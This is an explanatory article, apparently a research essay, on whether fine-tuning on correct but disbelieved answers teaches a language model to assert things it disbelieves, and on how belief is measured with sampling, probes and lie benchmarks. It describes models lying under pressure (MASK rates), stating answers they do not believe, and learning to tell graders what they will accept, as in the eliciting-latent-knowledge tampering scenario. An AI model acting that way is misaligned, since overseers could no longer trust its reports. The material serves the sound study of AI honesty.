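# Does training a model on correct answers it disbelieves teach it to assert things against its beliefs?

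## The question: correct answers that a model does not believe

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by giving a probability to every possible next piece and choosing among the likely ones. Developers usually train such a model further on example questions with good answers. The people who write those answers try to make them correct, but they usually cannot tell whether the model already believed them.

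Suppose that a model, asked for the capital of Australia, assigns 90% probability to Sydney and 5% to Canberra, the correct answer, with the rest spread over other cities. Its developers fine-tune it on the answer "Canberra" until it gives that answer. The model may have stopped treating Sydney as the capital. Or it may have learned only to answer "Canberra" to this question, while still treating Sydney as the capital everywhere else. In that case, the training has rewarded the model for asserting something it takes to be false, which raises the question of whether it will now do the same on other subjects.

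A model's belief here means the answer it treats as true across measurements and contexts. The 90% is only one measurement, and it doesn't settle what the model believes, because a model that has read many people calling Sydney the capital might just be predicting what people write. The AI researcher Owain Evans raises this worry about OpenAI's early model GPT-3 in *Truthful and honest AI*, a note on research directions, asking whether a model that can predict a scientist's "Yes" and a layperson's "No" thereby knows that the answer is yes. The Australian example assumes that the other measurements agree and that the model believes Sydney is the capital.

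### How training gets the model to say Canberra

The model most likely picked up the mistake about Sydney in pretraining, when developers adjust its weights (the internal numbers that determine its output) so that it better predicts each next word in a very large body of text. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, points out that a model at this stage is not good at answering questions. It may respond to a question with an answer or with a string of further questions, because either can naturally follow a question in ordinary text.

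Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further to reproduce given answers to given prompts. It keeps the same objective but uses different text. The developers supply the question with the answer "Canberra", called the label, and adjust the weights to make the label more probable. Training reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the label. The model gave "Canberra" 5%, so the loss is about 3.0. If the label were "Sydney", which the model gave 90%, the loss would be about 0.1. The Canberra example therefore changes the weights much more than an example whose label the model already considers probable.

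This calculation depends only on the probability the model gives "Canberra" after this question, not on what the model believes about Australia. Any change to the weights that raises that probability counts as an improvement.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a human or automatic grader scores them. The model in the example would say Sydney about nine times in ten and get a low score. About one time in twenty it would say Canberra and get a high score, and training would make that answer more common. Here too, the model might learn to say Canberra without believing it, because the score depends only on the answer it gives.

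### True answers that are dishonest, false answers that are honest

The standard vocabulary for this comes from Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*. A truthful system says what is true, and an honest system says what it believes to be true. In their logical form, for every statement S:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then the system believes S.

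A statement is truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it matches what the system believes. A system that never states anything passes both tests, so developers also want it to answer. Evans and colleagues allow the word "truthful" for a system that only rarely states falsehoods, but they reserve "honest" for one that is completely honest.

Before fine-tuning, the model that says "Sydney" is honest but wrong. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a human example. A football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When the linesmen make a mistaken offside call and the referee repeats it, the referee is being honest, but the call is not truthful. After fine-tuning, if the model still believes the answer is Sydney, it is truthful but dishonest when it says "Canberra". Evans's example is a system that believes the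 Earth is flat but says it is round to do better on science quizzes. The Canberra case is nearly the same, with a fine-tuning loss in place of the quiz.

Ordinary accuracy tests count a correct answer as a success even when the model disbelieves it. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) divide untruthful answers into capability failures, where a model faithfully reports a wrong belief, and dishonesty, where it does not report its belief. They argue that the usual evaluations cannot distinguish the two. A true answer that the model disbelieves falls into neither category, because the division covers only untruthful answers.

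Some philosophers object that honesty requires more than saying only what one believes. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) cites the case of Mary, whose new boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex this week. She replies that her ex has been ill for two weeks, which is true and which she believes, though she had a date with him the night before. The objection is fair, but it matters less here because a one-word answer to a factual question leaves little room to mislead by choosing which truths to tell.

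### Which labels are at issue

Whether a label is true and whether the model believed it are separate matters, which gives four combinations.

| | The model believed the label before training | The model disbelieved the label before training |
|---|---|---|
| True label | "Canberra", for a model that already has it right. The trained answer is truthful and honest. | "Canberra", for the model that believes Sydney. The trained answer is truthful, and honest only if the belief changes. This is the case in question. |
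| False label | "Sydney", for the model that believes Sydney. The trained answer is honest but untruthful. | "Melbourne", for the model that believes Sydney. The trained answer is untruthful, and dishonest unless the belief changes. |

A disbelieved correct label is a true training answer that, before training, the model rates as less likely than some other answer.

Most of the relevant experiments use labels that are both false and disbelieved. The argument for applying their results to correct but disbelieved labels is that a model has no access to the truth apart from what it has learned. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) argue in *Knowingly Wrong* that a model cannot tell a correct update from a falsehood if both contradict what it has already learned. They tested only false answers, so their experiments don't show whether this holds for correct ones.

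The two cases may also differ because a true label usually has support elsewhere in the model's training data. Texts that place Australia's parliament and High Court in Canberra support the label "Canberra" over "Sydney". The label "Melbourne" has much less support. Training on true labels may therefore change beliefs more easily than training on false ones, and experiments with false labels may exaggerate how often the old belief survives.

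One experiment in *Spilling the Beans* (2025) used correct labels that contradicted the model's beliefs. The model was trained to admit its false answers, and this training mostly stopped generalising when the admissions were true but the model didn't believe them.

### Not knowing and being wrong

The best-known warning about training on correct answers concerns answers the model doesn't know, rather than answers it disbelieves. In a talk reported by The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman discussed fine-tuning a model on the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If the model doesn't already know the answer, *Solo*, the training teaches it to make up answers when it doesn't know them.

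That is an unknown fact, meaning the model has no settled answer. It might spread its probability evenly over twenty possible titles, giving 5% to each. The model in the Australian example also gives 5% to the label, but because it is nearly sure of a different answer. The loss is 3.0 in both cases, so we can't tell ignorance from contradiction by the loss alone.

However, the honest answer would be "I don't know" for the film and "Sydney" for Australia. Training on unknown facts could teach a model to guess in the tone of someone who knows. The forum post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* describes how a model imitating a better-informed person fills in the missing information with a guess, then acts as confidently as if it had observed it. Training on answers that contradict its beliefs could teach a model something arguably worse, which is to believe one answer and give another. Goldberg's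 version of the warning considers a model that knows the answer and a model that does not. The model that is sure of Sydney fits neither description well, and evidence about unknown facts does not automatically apply to it.

### Four things the training could change

It helps to ask the model four new questions after it has learned to say Canberra. The first is where Australia's parliament sits. The second is the capital of Turkey, which it also got wrong before training (it believed Istanbul), and the third is the capital of France, which it had right. The fourth is whether a person on the Moon can see the Great Wall of China. Suppose the model correctly believes the answer is no, but the people who grade it share the popular belief that the answer is yes.

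(a) The training could change the belief itself. The model would then place the parliament in Canberra, still answer Paris, and say no about the Great Wall. For Turkey it would probably still say Istanbul, unless it had learned more broadly that a capital is often not a country's most famous city, in which case it would say Ankara and believe it. Either way, its statements would still match its beliefs. A changed belief should also affect more than the trained sentence. Following earlier work, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), a study of false facts, tests whether a model uses the fact in related problems, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally similarly to genuine knowledge.

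KastanDay, a reader of Goldberg's post, argued for this outcome. If fine-tuning adjusts all of a network's weights, KastanDay reasoned, it should update the stored knowledge along with the output, much as pretraining does, and nobody thinks pretraining teaches a model to lie. Evans and colleagues warn of a similar process, which they call "strategic delusion". When training rewards both honesty and a particular falsehood, a system can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood. If the trained answer were true, the same process would correct a mistake. However, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found models that stated the trained answers while their multiple-choice probabilities still favoured the old ones. This shows that a model's stated answers can change without a matching change in its beliefs. It doesn't settle what full fine-tuning on true answers would do, because the trained answers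 were false and the training adjusted only a small set of added weights.

(b) The training could instead teach the model a general habit of asserting answers without believing them. What it says would then depend less on what it believes, even on subjects unrelated to Australia. Asked for the capital of Turkey, it might be as likely to say Izmir as Ankara. In a bad case, it would say Lyon is the capital of France while still representing Paris as the capital. A training set full of answers the model already believed would work against such a crude failure, since each of those examples rewards saying what it believes. The habit might then appear only on questions unlike those in the set.

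Goldberg argues that a model that generalises from answers it did not know has in effect learned to make things up. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* offers some support, because a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the answers it saw for unfamiliar training examples. Both sources concern facts the model does not know. The main evidence on answers that contradict a model's beliefs again comes from Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, who found that models behaved worse on unrelated questions the more they had disbelieved the false answers they were trained on.

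(c) Training could change only this one answer. The model says Canberra when asked for the capital, and perhaps when the question is slightly reworded, but places the parliament in Sydney. Its answers on Turkey, France and the Great Wall stay the same. Goldberg calls this kind of memorisation harmless but not very effective. It leaves the model with one dishonest sentence and an inconsistency that a user could run into, but not a habit of asserting things it disbelieves.

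(d) The model could learn to say what the grader will mark as right. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes this problem in *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. Developers train a model on questions that people can answer reliably, hoping that it learns to report what it believes. But predicting what a person would answer also gives a low loss on that data. A model that had learned to do this would place the parliament in Canberra, say Paris for France, and say Ankara for Turkey if it expected the grader to know that. It would say yes to the Great Wall question, against its own correct belief.

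Correct labels that the model disbelieves bear directly on this last possibility. When the model believes the label, reporting its belief and predicting the grader produce the same answer, so the training data cannot favour either. In the Australia example, a model that reports its belief answers "Sydney" and gets a loss of 3.0, while one that predicts the grader well answers "Canberra" and gets a loss near zero. Unless the belief changes, every such example favours predicting the grader over honesty. But using correct labels that the model already believes does not remove the risk. Friedl and colleagues prove that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest system, even when all of that feedback is correct.

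These outcomes can occur together. A model might revise its belief about Australia, memorise an answer about Turkey, and develop a slight general tendency to guess.

### Why it matters what the model believes

Whether a model believes its answer matters little when the question is the capital of Australia, because anyone can look it up and a user who reads "Canberra" is well served either way. The difficulty is with questions that nobody can look up. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show if people carry out a given plan. Some plans would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy humans regardless of what is happening. The model "knows" about the tampering, but the predicted footage does not show it. People would have to get that information from the model, and its report is useful only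 if it reflects what the model has represented.

Evans writes that if a model reported honestly, developers could build its own account of its actions' consequences into its training signal when those consequences are too complicated for people to evaluate. If fine-tuning has changed the model's beliefs and left its honesty alone, that account is as accurate as the model's knowledge. If fine-tuning has taught the model to predict the grader, the account matches what the grader would have thought, and the developers learn nothing from it. A general habit of asserting things without believing them is worse, because the account might then contradict what the model knows for reasons no one could anticipate.

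Evans and colleagues recommend holding AI systems to a standard of truthfulness rather than honesty, and by that standard the label "Canberra" looks unobjectionable. They have good reasons. Nobody has to settle what it means for a program to believe something, and they argue that a fully truthful system is almost guaranteed to be honest as well. But that guarantee depends on the system being fully truthful, and developers can train for truth only on questions whose answers they have. A model that says whatever a well-informed grader would accept is truthful on all of those questions.

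## How studies measure what a model believes

To tell how training on the answer "Canberra" changed a model, researchers have to establish that it believed Australia's capital was Sydney before training, and what it believes afterwards. They infer these beliefs from the model's answers, the probabilities it gives, or its activations, which are the numbers its layers compute while it processes a text. These measures often disagree, so whether a model counts as disbelieving a label can depend on which measure a study used.

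### Sampling answers under varied prompts

The most direct method is to ask the question many times and count the correct answers. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, turned this into a procedure called SliCK, which sorts training examples by how well the model already knows the answer. They applied it to correct answers only, using Google's PaLM 2-S before any fine-tuning. For each question they did the following:

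1. They built ten prompts, each of which showed the model four similar questions with their answers before asking the real one.
2. For each prompt they took the greedy answer, which the model produces by picking the most probable next piece of text at every step.
3. For each prompt they also drew 16 answers at random at temperature 0.5, a setting that favours likely answers but lets some others through.
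4. They compared the 10 greedy answers and the 160 sampled ones with the correct answer.

| Category | Rule | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Every greedy answer is correct | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are correct | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda, but the model sometimes says Belmopan) | 23% |
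| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is correct, but at least one sampled answer is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist, but the model also says film director, actor and musician) | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer is correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County, but the model names Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas) | 36% |

The Unknown category does pick out facts that the model lacks. After fine-tuning on other questions, the model still got at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right. The share of facts in each category varies between studies. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) used 20 prompts per question and put 46.6% of its facts in HighlyKnown and only about 16% in Unknown.

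SliCK has a serious gap for disbelieved labels because it records whether the correct answer ever appears, but not whether the wrong answers agree with each other. The model placed Benedict in four different states, which suggests that it didn't know the answer. If it had answered Louisiana all 170 times, which would suggest a false belief, SliCK would have assigned the same category.

For the model that gives Sydney 90% and Canberra 5%, sampling at temperature 0.5 in effect squares the probabilities and rescales them, which shrinks Canberra's to about 0.3%. If the ten prompts don't change the model's probabilities, there is about a 40% chance that "Canberra" appears at least once in 160 samples. Chance would decide whether the example was classed as WeaklyKnown or Unknown, and neither category would show that the model was nearly sure of Sydney. A study of disbelieved labels therefore also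 has to count how often the model repeats the same wrong answer.

A model may also answer wrongly because the question failed to bring out a fact it has stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it when given the passage that led up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could usually answer four questions about it, two in each direction (where Oasis played their first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without first writing out their reasoning. Across models, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that a model could not recall directly. A wrong answer given without reasoning is therefore fairly weak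 evidence of a wrong belief.

### Probabilities on given options

In a multiple-choice test, the researcher lists the possible answers, such as "A. Sydney" and "B. Canberra", and reads off the probability the model gives each letter. This takes one pass through the model and directly compares the label with the other answers. In a related method, P(True), the researcher shows the model a question with one proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true, and reads off the probability of "True".

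Multiple-choice questions show the model the correct answer, and recognising an answer can be easier than producing it. Calderon and colleagues found that models did worse on questions that reversed the order in which the source text mentioned two things, but not when those questions were multiple-choice. A model that answers "Sydney" when asked to name Australia's capital might still pick Canberra from a list.

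The format can also distort the probabilities. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, and the model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. But its score for "YES" tended to exceed its score for "NO" by more when the conclusion was valid. In random pairs of one valid and one invalid conclusion, the gap was larger for the valid one 89% of the time. (This figure is the AUC, for which 50% is chance and 100% is perfect.) Counting an answer as "YES" only when the gap was large enough raised the accuracy to 81%.

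Replacing "YES" and "NO" with the arbitrary letters "A" and "B" caused a worse problem. Under one ordering of the options, the larger Qwen3-4B scored an AUC of 3%, so it had the answers almost perfectly backwards. A study that doesn't shuffle its options and vary its wording can misread a model's preference for a letter as a belief.

### Truth probes

A truth probe uses a model's activations instead of its answers, which is useful here because fine-tuning changes the answers. To build one, researchers run statements they know to be true or false through the model and record its activations at one layer, often at the last word. They then fit a simple classifier, usually a weighted sum of those activations, to separate the true statements from the false ones. The classifier can then take a new statement, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia", and give a score for how true the model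 represents it to be.

The classifier learns whatever separates its examples, which may not be truth. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe their earlier tests of probes whose training sentences contained no negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

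Some of this fragility lies in the models rather than the probes. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered statements with typos, odd word order, negation and translation, and fitted new probes to the altered versions. Even with the new probes, true and false statements became harder to separate as the wording moved away from ordinary text. Asking the model directly doesn't avoid the problem, because P(True) deteriorated faster than the probes did.

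A probe's reading can also reverse during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in the activations of Google's Gemma 3 that separated factual from non-factual answers, and used it as a probe. After they told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples, the probe scored false answers as factual. They then refitted the probe with opposite-day examples included, so that this instruction no longer reversed its readings. The refitted probe still reversed on questions about the model's consciousness after a long conversation on that subject, while its readings on basic science stayed roughly the same. We can't tell from the readings alone whether the model's beliefs changed or whether it took on a role and the probe read what suited the role.

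In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) fitted a probe to the first answers of Qwen2.5-7B and then left it unchanged. The probe's score rose both when the model kept a wrong answer and when it switched to the correct one, so it seemed to follow whichever answer the model was going to stick with. On questions the probe had not seen, this held for that model but not for four others. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) lists as a limitation that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it.

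Correct labels also make probe results harder to interpret. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that if the true answer and the prescribed answer always coincide in a probe's examples, those examples do not determine which of the two the probe reads. After a model is fine-tuned on "Canberra", that answer is both true and prescribed, so a high probe score could mean that the model now believes it, or only that the model represents it as the expected answer. Distinguishing these possibilities requires cases where the true and prescribed answers differ, which is one good reason to run experiments with false labels even when the question is about correct ones.

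### Asking neutrally and under pressure

Another approach compares the answers a model gives with and without a reason to lie. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) treat the answer a model gives when it isn't pressed to lie as its belief, provided it answers related questions consistently. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. They ask about the fact three times in neutral terms and, for yes-or-no facts, add two indirect questions. Then they raise the same fact in a prompt that gives the model a reason to lie, for instance by making it the spokesperson for someone with a criminal conviction. Another language model judges which position each response takes.

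If the neutral answers conflict, the example counts as "no belief". If they agree and the model's answer under pressure contradicts them, it counts as a lie. By this measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in about 27% of cases and Grok 2, an older model from xAI, in 63%. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but tended to be less honest.

The labels behind these percentages are noisy. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic procedure on 86.4% of them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) reports low agreement between MASK's labels and those of a language model that read the whole transcript. When its authors inspected examples, they often sided with the language model. They think such errors matter less for comparing the honesty of models than for identifying individual lies.

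In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) built a much larger dataset in a similar way, with about 200,000 examples from eight families of models. They recorded each model's neutral answer, asked again under pressure, and had GPT-5 review the contradictions. The review changed about a quarter of the labels. Some contradictions probably came from a model with no firm view whose answer shifted with the wording. In others, the prompt may have changed the belief itself. For example, a model playing a company's press officer might represent the company's account as true while it plays the part, and so contradict its earlier answer without lying.

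Both datasets use a model's neutral answer to measure its belief, and fine-tuning on "Canberra" changes that answer. If the model has learned only to say "Canberra" when asked for the capital, it will say so even without pressure, and its answers to direct questions will make Canberra look like its belief. Only indirect questions, such as where Australia's parliament sits, could reveal that it still treats Sydney as the capital. Comparing neutral and pressured answers is therefore more useful for establishing what a model believed before training, or what it believes on subjects the training did not cover.

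### When activations and answers disagree

Probes and answers have been at odds since researchers first compared them, and early on some concluded that the models were lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined this in GPT-2-XL and GPT-J, two models that are now very old. Probes were more accurate than the models' own answers on all three sets of questions. For GPT-J, the advantage ranged from under one percentage point on general yes-or-no questions to about 20 points on a collection of short factual claims. They distinguished three kinds of disagreement:

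- Confabulation: the model gives a confident wrong answer while the probe is unsure.
- "Deception": both are confident, and the probe is right while the model's answer is wrong. They kept the quotation marks because they were not attributing any intention to the model.
- Heterogeneity: the probe does better on some questions and the model's answers do better on others.

Confident contradictions were rare except on the short factual claims, where the probe also made many errors. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, meaning that their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. For example, if the model assigns 90% probability to a wrong answer and the probe assigns 52% to the correct one, the probe counts as correct. But 52% is barely better than a coin toss, so it would be odd to conclude that the model secretly knew the answer.

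The comparison also favoured the probes, because they were trained on many labelled examples and the models on none. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on true answers, its own answers became more accurate than the probe on two of the three sets.

Stronger evidence came from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they drew 1,000 answers, added the correct one if it was missing, and scored every answer with several measures. Their definition of knowledge depends on how a measure ranks the answers:

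K = (pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer in which the correct one scores higher) ÷ (all such pairs)

A K of 1 means the scoring method ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one. When answers were scored with a probe, K was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than with the best measure based on the model's output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. The researchers call this excess hidden knowledge. To reduce the chance that the probe had simply learned the facts, they kept the test facts out of its training and trained it mainly on questions the model could already answer.

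Villuri and colleagues dispute how much of this knowledge is hidden. In their logic task, the output probabilities already contained most of what a probe could read, but the badly placed cut-off obscured it. The probe's remaining advantage in AUC was 7.6 percentage points for the smallest model and 0.8 for one with 8 billion parameters. The cut-off doesn't explain the result on factual questions, though, because K depends only on the order of the answers, which moving a cut-off doesn't change. Calderon and colleagues offer what may be a better explanation, suggesting that some apparently hidden facts would come out under a different prompt. Either way, a model can have more stored than its usual answer shows.

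### One question, three verdicts

One of the questions in *Inside-Out* was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

| Answer | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
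| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order (K) | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

What the model writes indicates that it believes BMW makes the Volvo B58. P(True) does not clearly separate Volvo Buses from BMW Group, and it gives four of the six candidates a score above 0.9, including two wrong ones. The probe ranks both correct answers above all the wrong ones, with Volvo Buses first, but its score for Volvo Buses is below one half, so it does not rate that answer as more likely correct than not.

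Suppose a developer fine-tunes this model on the label "Volvo Buses". The model never wrote that answer in 1,000 attempts, so the loss is very high and the model seems to strongly disbelieve the label. If its usual answer, "BMW", reflects its belief, the training rewards it for asserting something it takes to be false. But if the probe is a better measure of its belief, the model already believed the correct answer and went against that belief when it wrote "BMW", so the training teaches it to say what it believes.

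Some labels that look disbelieved are actually believed, and training on them should encourage honesty rather than undermine it. These labels are probably a minority. The model got 56% of the questions wrong in all 1,000 sampled answers. In 7.2% of all questions, it also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one. That is roughly one in eight of the questions the model always got wrong. For many of the others, the model must have not known the answer rather than been confidently mistaken, since most of the questions were obscure. The proportion could be different for a familiar subject such as the capital of Australia.

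### What would make an internal state a belief

To say that the probe is the better guide, one needs some account of what makes an internal state a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the state is mostly right about plain facts that the model should know. This leaves room for mistakes, so a model can still believe that Sydney is the capital.
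- Coherence: if the model represents "Canberra is the capital" as true, it represents "Canberra is not the capital" as false, and rewording the sentence makes little difference.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading the state works across subjects, from cities to arithmetic.
- Use: the model relies on the state when it works out what to write.

Accuracy alone cannot show that a probe measures a model's beliefs, because on any set of settled facts many other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. Coherence doesn't rule out these properties either, since most Westerners' beliefs are also fairly consistent. Existing probes meet the coherence condition only partly, as their failures with negation and rewording show. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a belief must also be stable over time, and the reversals during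 conversations make that question harder to avoid.

Information counts as a belief only if the model uses it, so decoding a fact from the model's activations does not show that the model believes it. For example, a model may have learned both that many people call Sydney the capital of Australia and that reference works say it is Canberra. Its activations could carry both pieces of information, and a classifier trained on suitable examples could extract either one. But that wouldn't show which answer the model relies on when it plans a trip to the Australian parliament.

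To test whether a model uses an internal state, researchers have to change that state and see whether the model's behaviour changes. In an illustration from Herrmann and Levinstein, a model must choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain, and it picks the umbrella. A researcher then pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model switches to the newspaper, it was probably using that state. Similarly, one could push "Canberra is the capital of Australia" towards false and ask the model where the country's parliament sits. If the answer stays the same, the probe may have found information that the model doesn't use to answer the question.

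Such tests are still limited. Nobody fully understands how a model decides what to write, so it is often unclear how changing a belief should change its answers. A deceptive model would also rely on its true beliefs, but to produce false statements. Lampinen and colleagues found that pushing activations along the same direction could have very different effects at different points in a conversation, so a test result from one context may not hold in another.

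## Theory: what training on correct answers rewards

The fine-tuning loss depends only on the model's output, so we have to work out what besides a corrected belief would make the model answer "Canberra", and whether training favours that alternative.

### The loss and its gradient

A language model gives every possible next piece of text a raw score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. Raising one answer's logit makes that answer more probable and the others less so. Suppose for simplicity that each city's name is a single piece of text. If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 5%, the loss on that answer is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

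Training reduces the loss by following its gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each logit rises. For the standard fine-tuning loss, the gradient for an answer's logit equals the answer's probability, minus 1 if the answer is the label (*Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, 2026).

| Answer | Probability | Gradient on its logit |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra (the label) | 0.05 | 0.05 − 1 = −0.95 |
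| Sydney | 0.90 | +0.90 |
| All other cities together | 0.05 | +0.05 |

Training moves against the gradient, so Canberra's logit goes up and Sydney's goes down. If training could move the logits directly, one step of size 1 would raise Canberra from 5% to about 24% and lower Sydney to 67%. A second step would put Canberra ahead, at 54% to 36%. Real training changes the weights instead. The answers to many other questions depend on the same weights, so changing one answer can affect the others.

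The gradient also distinguishes disbelieved labels from unknown facts, which can have the same loss. If a model gives each of twenty film titles 5%, the gradient on the right title's logit is again −0.95, but the gradient on each of the other nineteen is only +0.05. Training on an unknown fact therefore raises the right answer and lowers many others slightly, whereas with a disbelieved label most of the downward push falls on the one answer the model would have given.

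Still, all these numbers are computed from the output probabilities. Suppose two versions of the model both give Canberra 99% after fine-tuning, but one also says the parliament is in Canberra while the other still tells visitors to go to Sydney to see it. Both have a loss of about 0.01 on the label and the same gradient on their logits. This training example therefore rewards changing the belief and changing only the report equally.

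We can't tell from theory alone which solution training reaches, because that depends on how the weights produce the answer. Training makes the largest changes to the weights that most influence the gap between "Canberra" and "Sydney" after this question. These may be the weights that store the link between Australia and Sydney, in which case the belief changes too, or they may be weights near the output that affect little besides this reply. KastanDay, a reader of Goldberg's post, expected full fine-tuning to update the stored knowledge but thought that tuning only the last few layers would not. Another reader, rama100, asked why the knowledge would stay the same even then.

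Other training examples can give the two versions different losses. If the training set also includes a question about where Australia's parliament sits, with "Canberra" as the label, the version that still believes Sydney is the capital has a high loss on that question, while the version with the changed belief doesn't. Training therefore favours a changed belief more when the model has to use a label in several ways than when the label appears in one fixed question.

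### Rewarding only what the model itself says

On-policy reinforcement learning scores only answers that the model being trained has written, so it can reinforce "Canberra" only when the model says it. If the model says it 5% of the time, the chance that it appears at least once in eight answers is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. Otherwise, the grader has no correct answer to reward. If the model said it only 0.1% of the time, the chance would fall below 1%, and the model might never produce the right answer during training.

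In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) rewrite the gradient of supervised fine-tuning as that of on-policy reinforcement learning with a reward for matching the label exactly, weighted by 1/p, where p is the probability the model gave the label. The weight is 20 for "Canberra", which the model gave 5%, and 1,000 for a label at 0.1%. Without the weight, the average push on Canberra's logit would be 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.048, instead of 0.95. Supervised fine-tuning therefore pushes hardest on the labels the model finds least probable, including those it disbelieves.

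Wu and colleagues think this is why supervised fine-tuning often generalises poorly. To fix it, they multiply the loss by p, which cancels the weight. Across five sets of maths problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained an average of 15.7 percentage points with this change and 2.1 with ordinary fine-tuning. They did not test factual questions or honesty. When a model disbelieves a correct label, their method would push it much less to say something it doesn't believe, but would also do little to correct the mistake.

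Reinforcement learning can still reward a model for answering "Canberra" when it doesn't believe that answer, but a grader can also mark "Sydney" wrong without telling the model what to say instead. Goldberg regards negative feedback as a large advantage in principle. A teacher who only gives examples can mislead the learner by leaving out important ones, whereas a learner that tries its own answers finds out which are wrong. Goldberg also argues that made-up answers score badly in the long run, so the model learns to rely on what it knows or to abstain.

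A reader, eminorhan, objected to this by pointing to a chart in OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. The chart showed that models with only supervised fine-tuning hallucinated less than models that also had reinforcement learning. Another reader, tomatopuree, replied that this was true only of the largest model and that the difference was small. The exchange settles little, since it concerns one chart about old models. A more basic problem for the present question is that Goldberg's argument assumes the model's knowledge is right. A model that is sure the answer is Sydney, when it isn't, gets bad scores when it relies on that belief.

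### Copying someone who knows more

A formula makes the argument about imitating a better-informed person more precise. Let h stand for the information that the person had and the model lacks, and let x be the person's answer. A model that imitates as well as it can will give x the probability

P(x) = Σ P(x | h) P(h), summed over every possible h.

Here P(h) is the probability the model assigns to h, and P(x | h) is the probability that the person would write x if h were true. Drawing an answer from this formula is the same as picking a value of h at random according to the model's probabilities, then answering like someone who had seen that this value was true.

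For example, suppose a villager watched the final of the local chess tournament and names the winner whenever anybody asks. The model has learned only that there were four finalists, and it gives them chances of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The villager never writes "I don't know", so a perfect imitator never does either. It picks a name at random according to those chances and states it as confidently as the villager, who saw the result. It is right 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 30% of the time. If it always named the favourite, it would be right 40% of the time.

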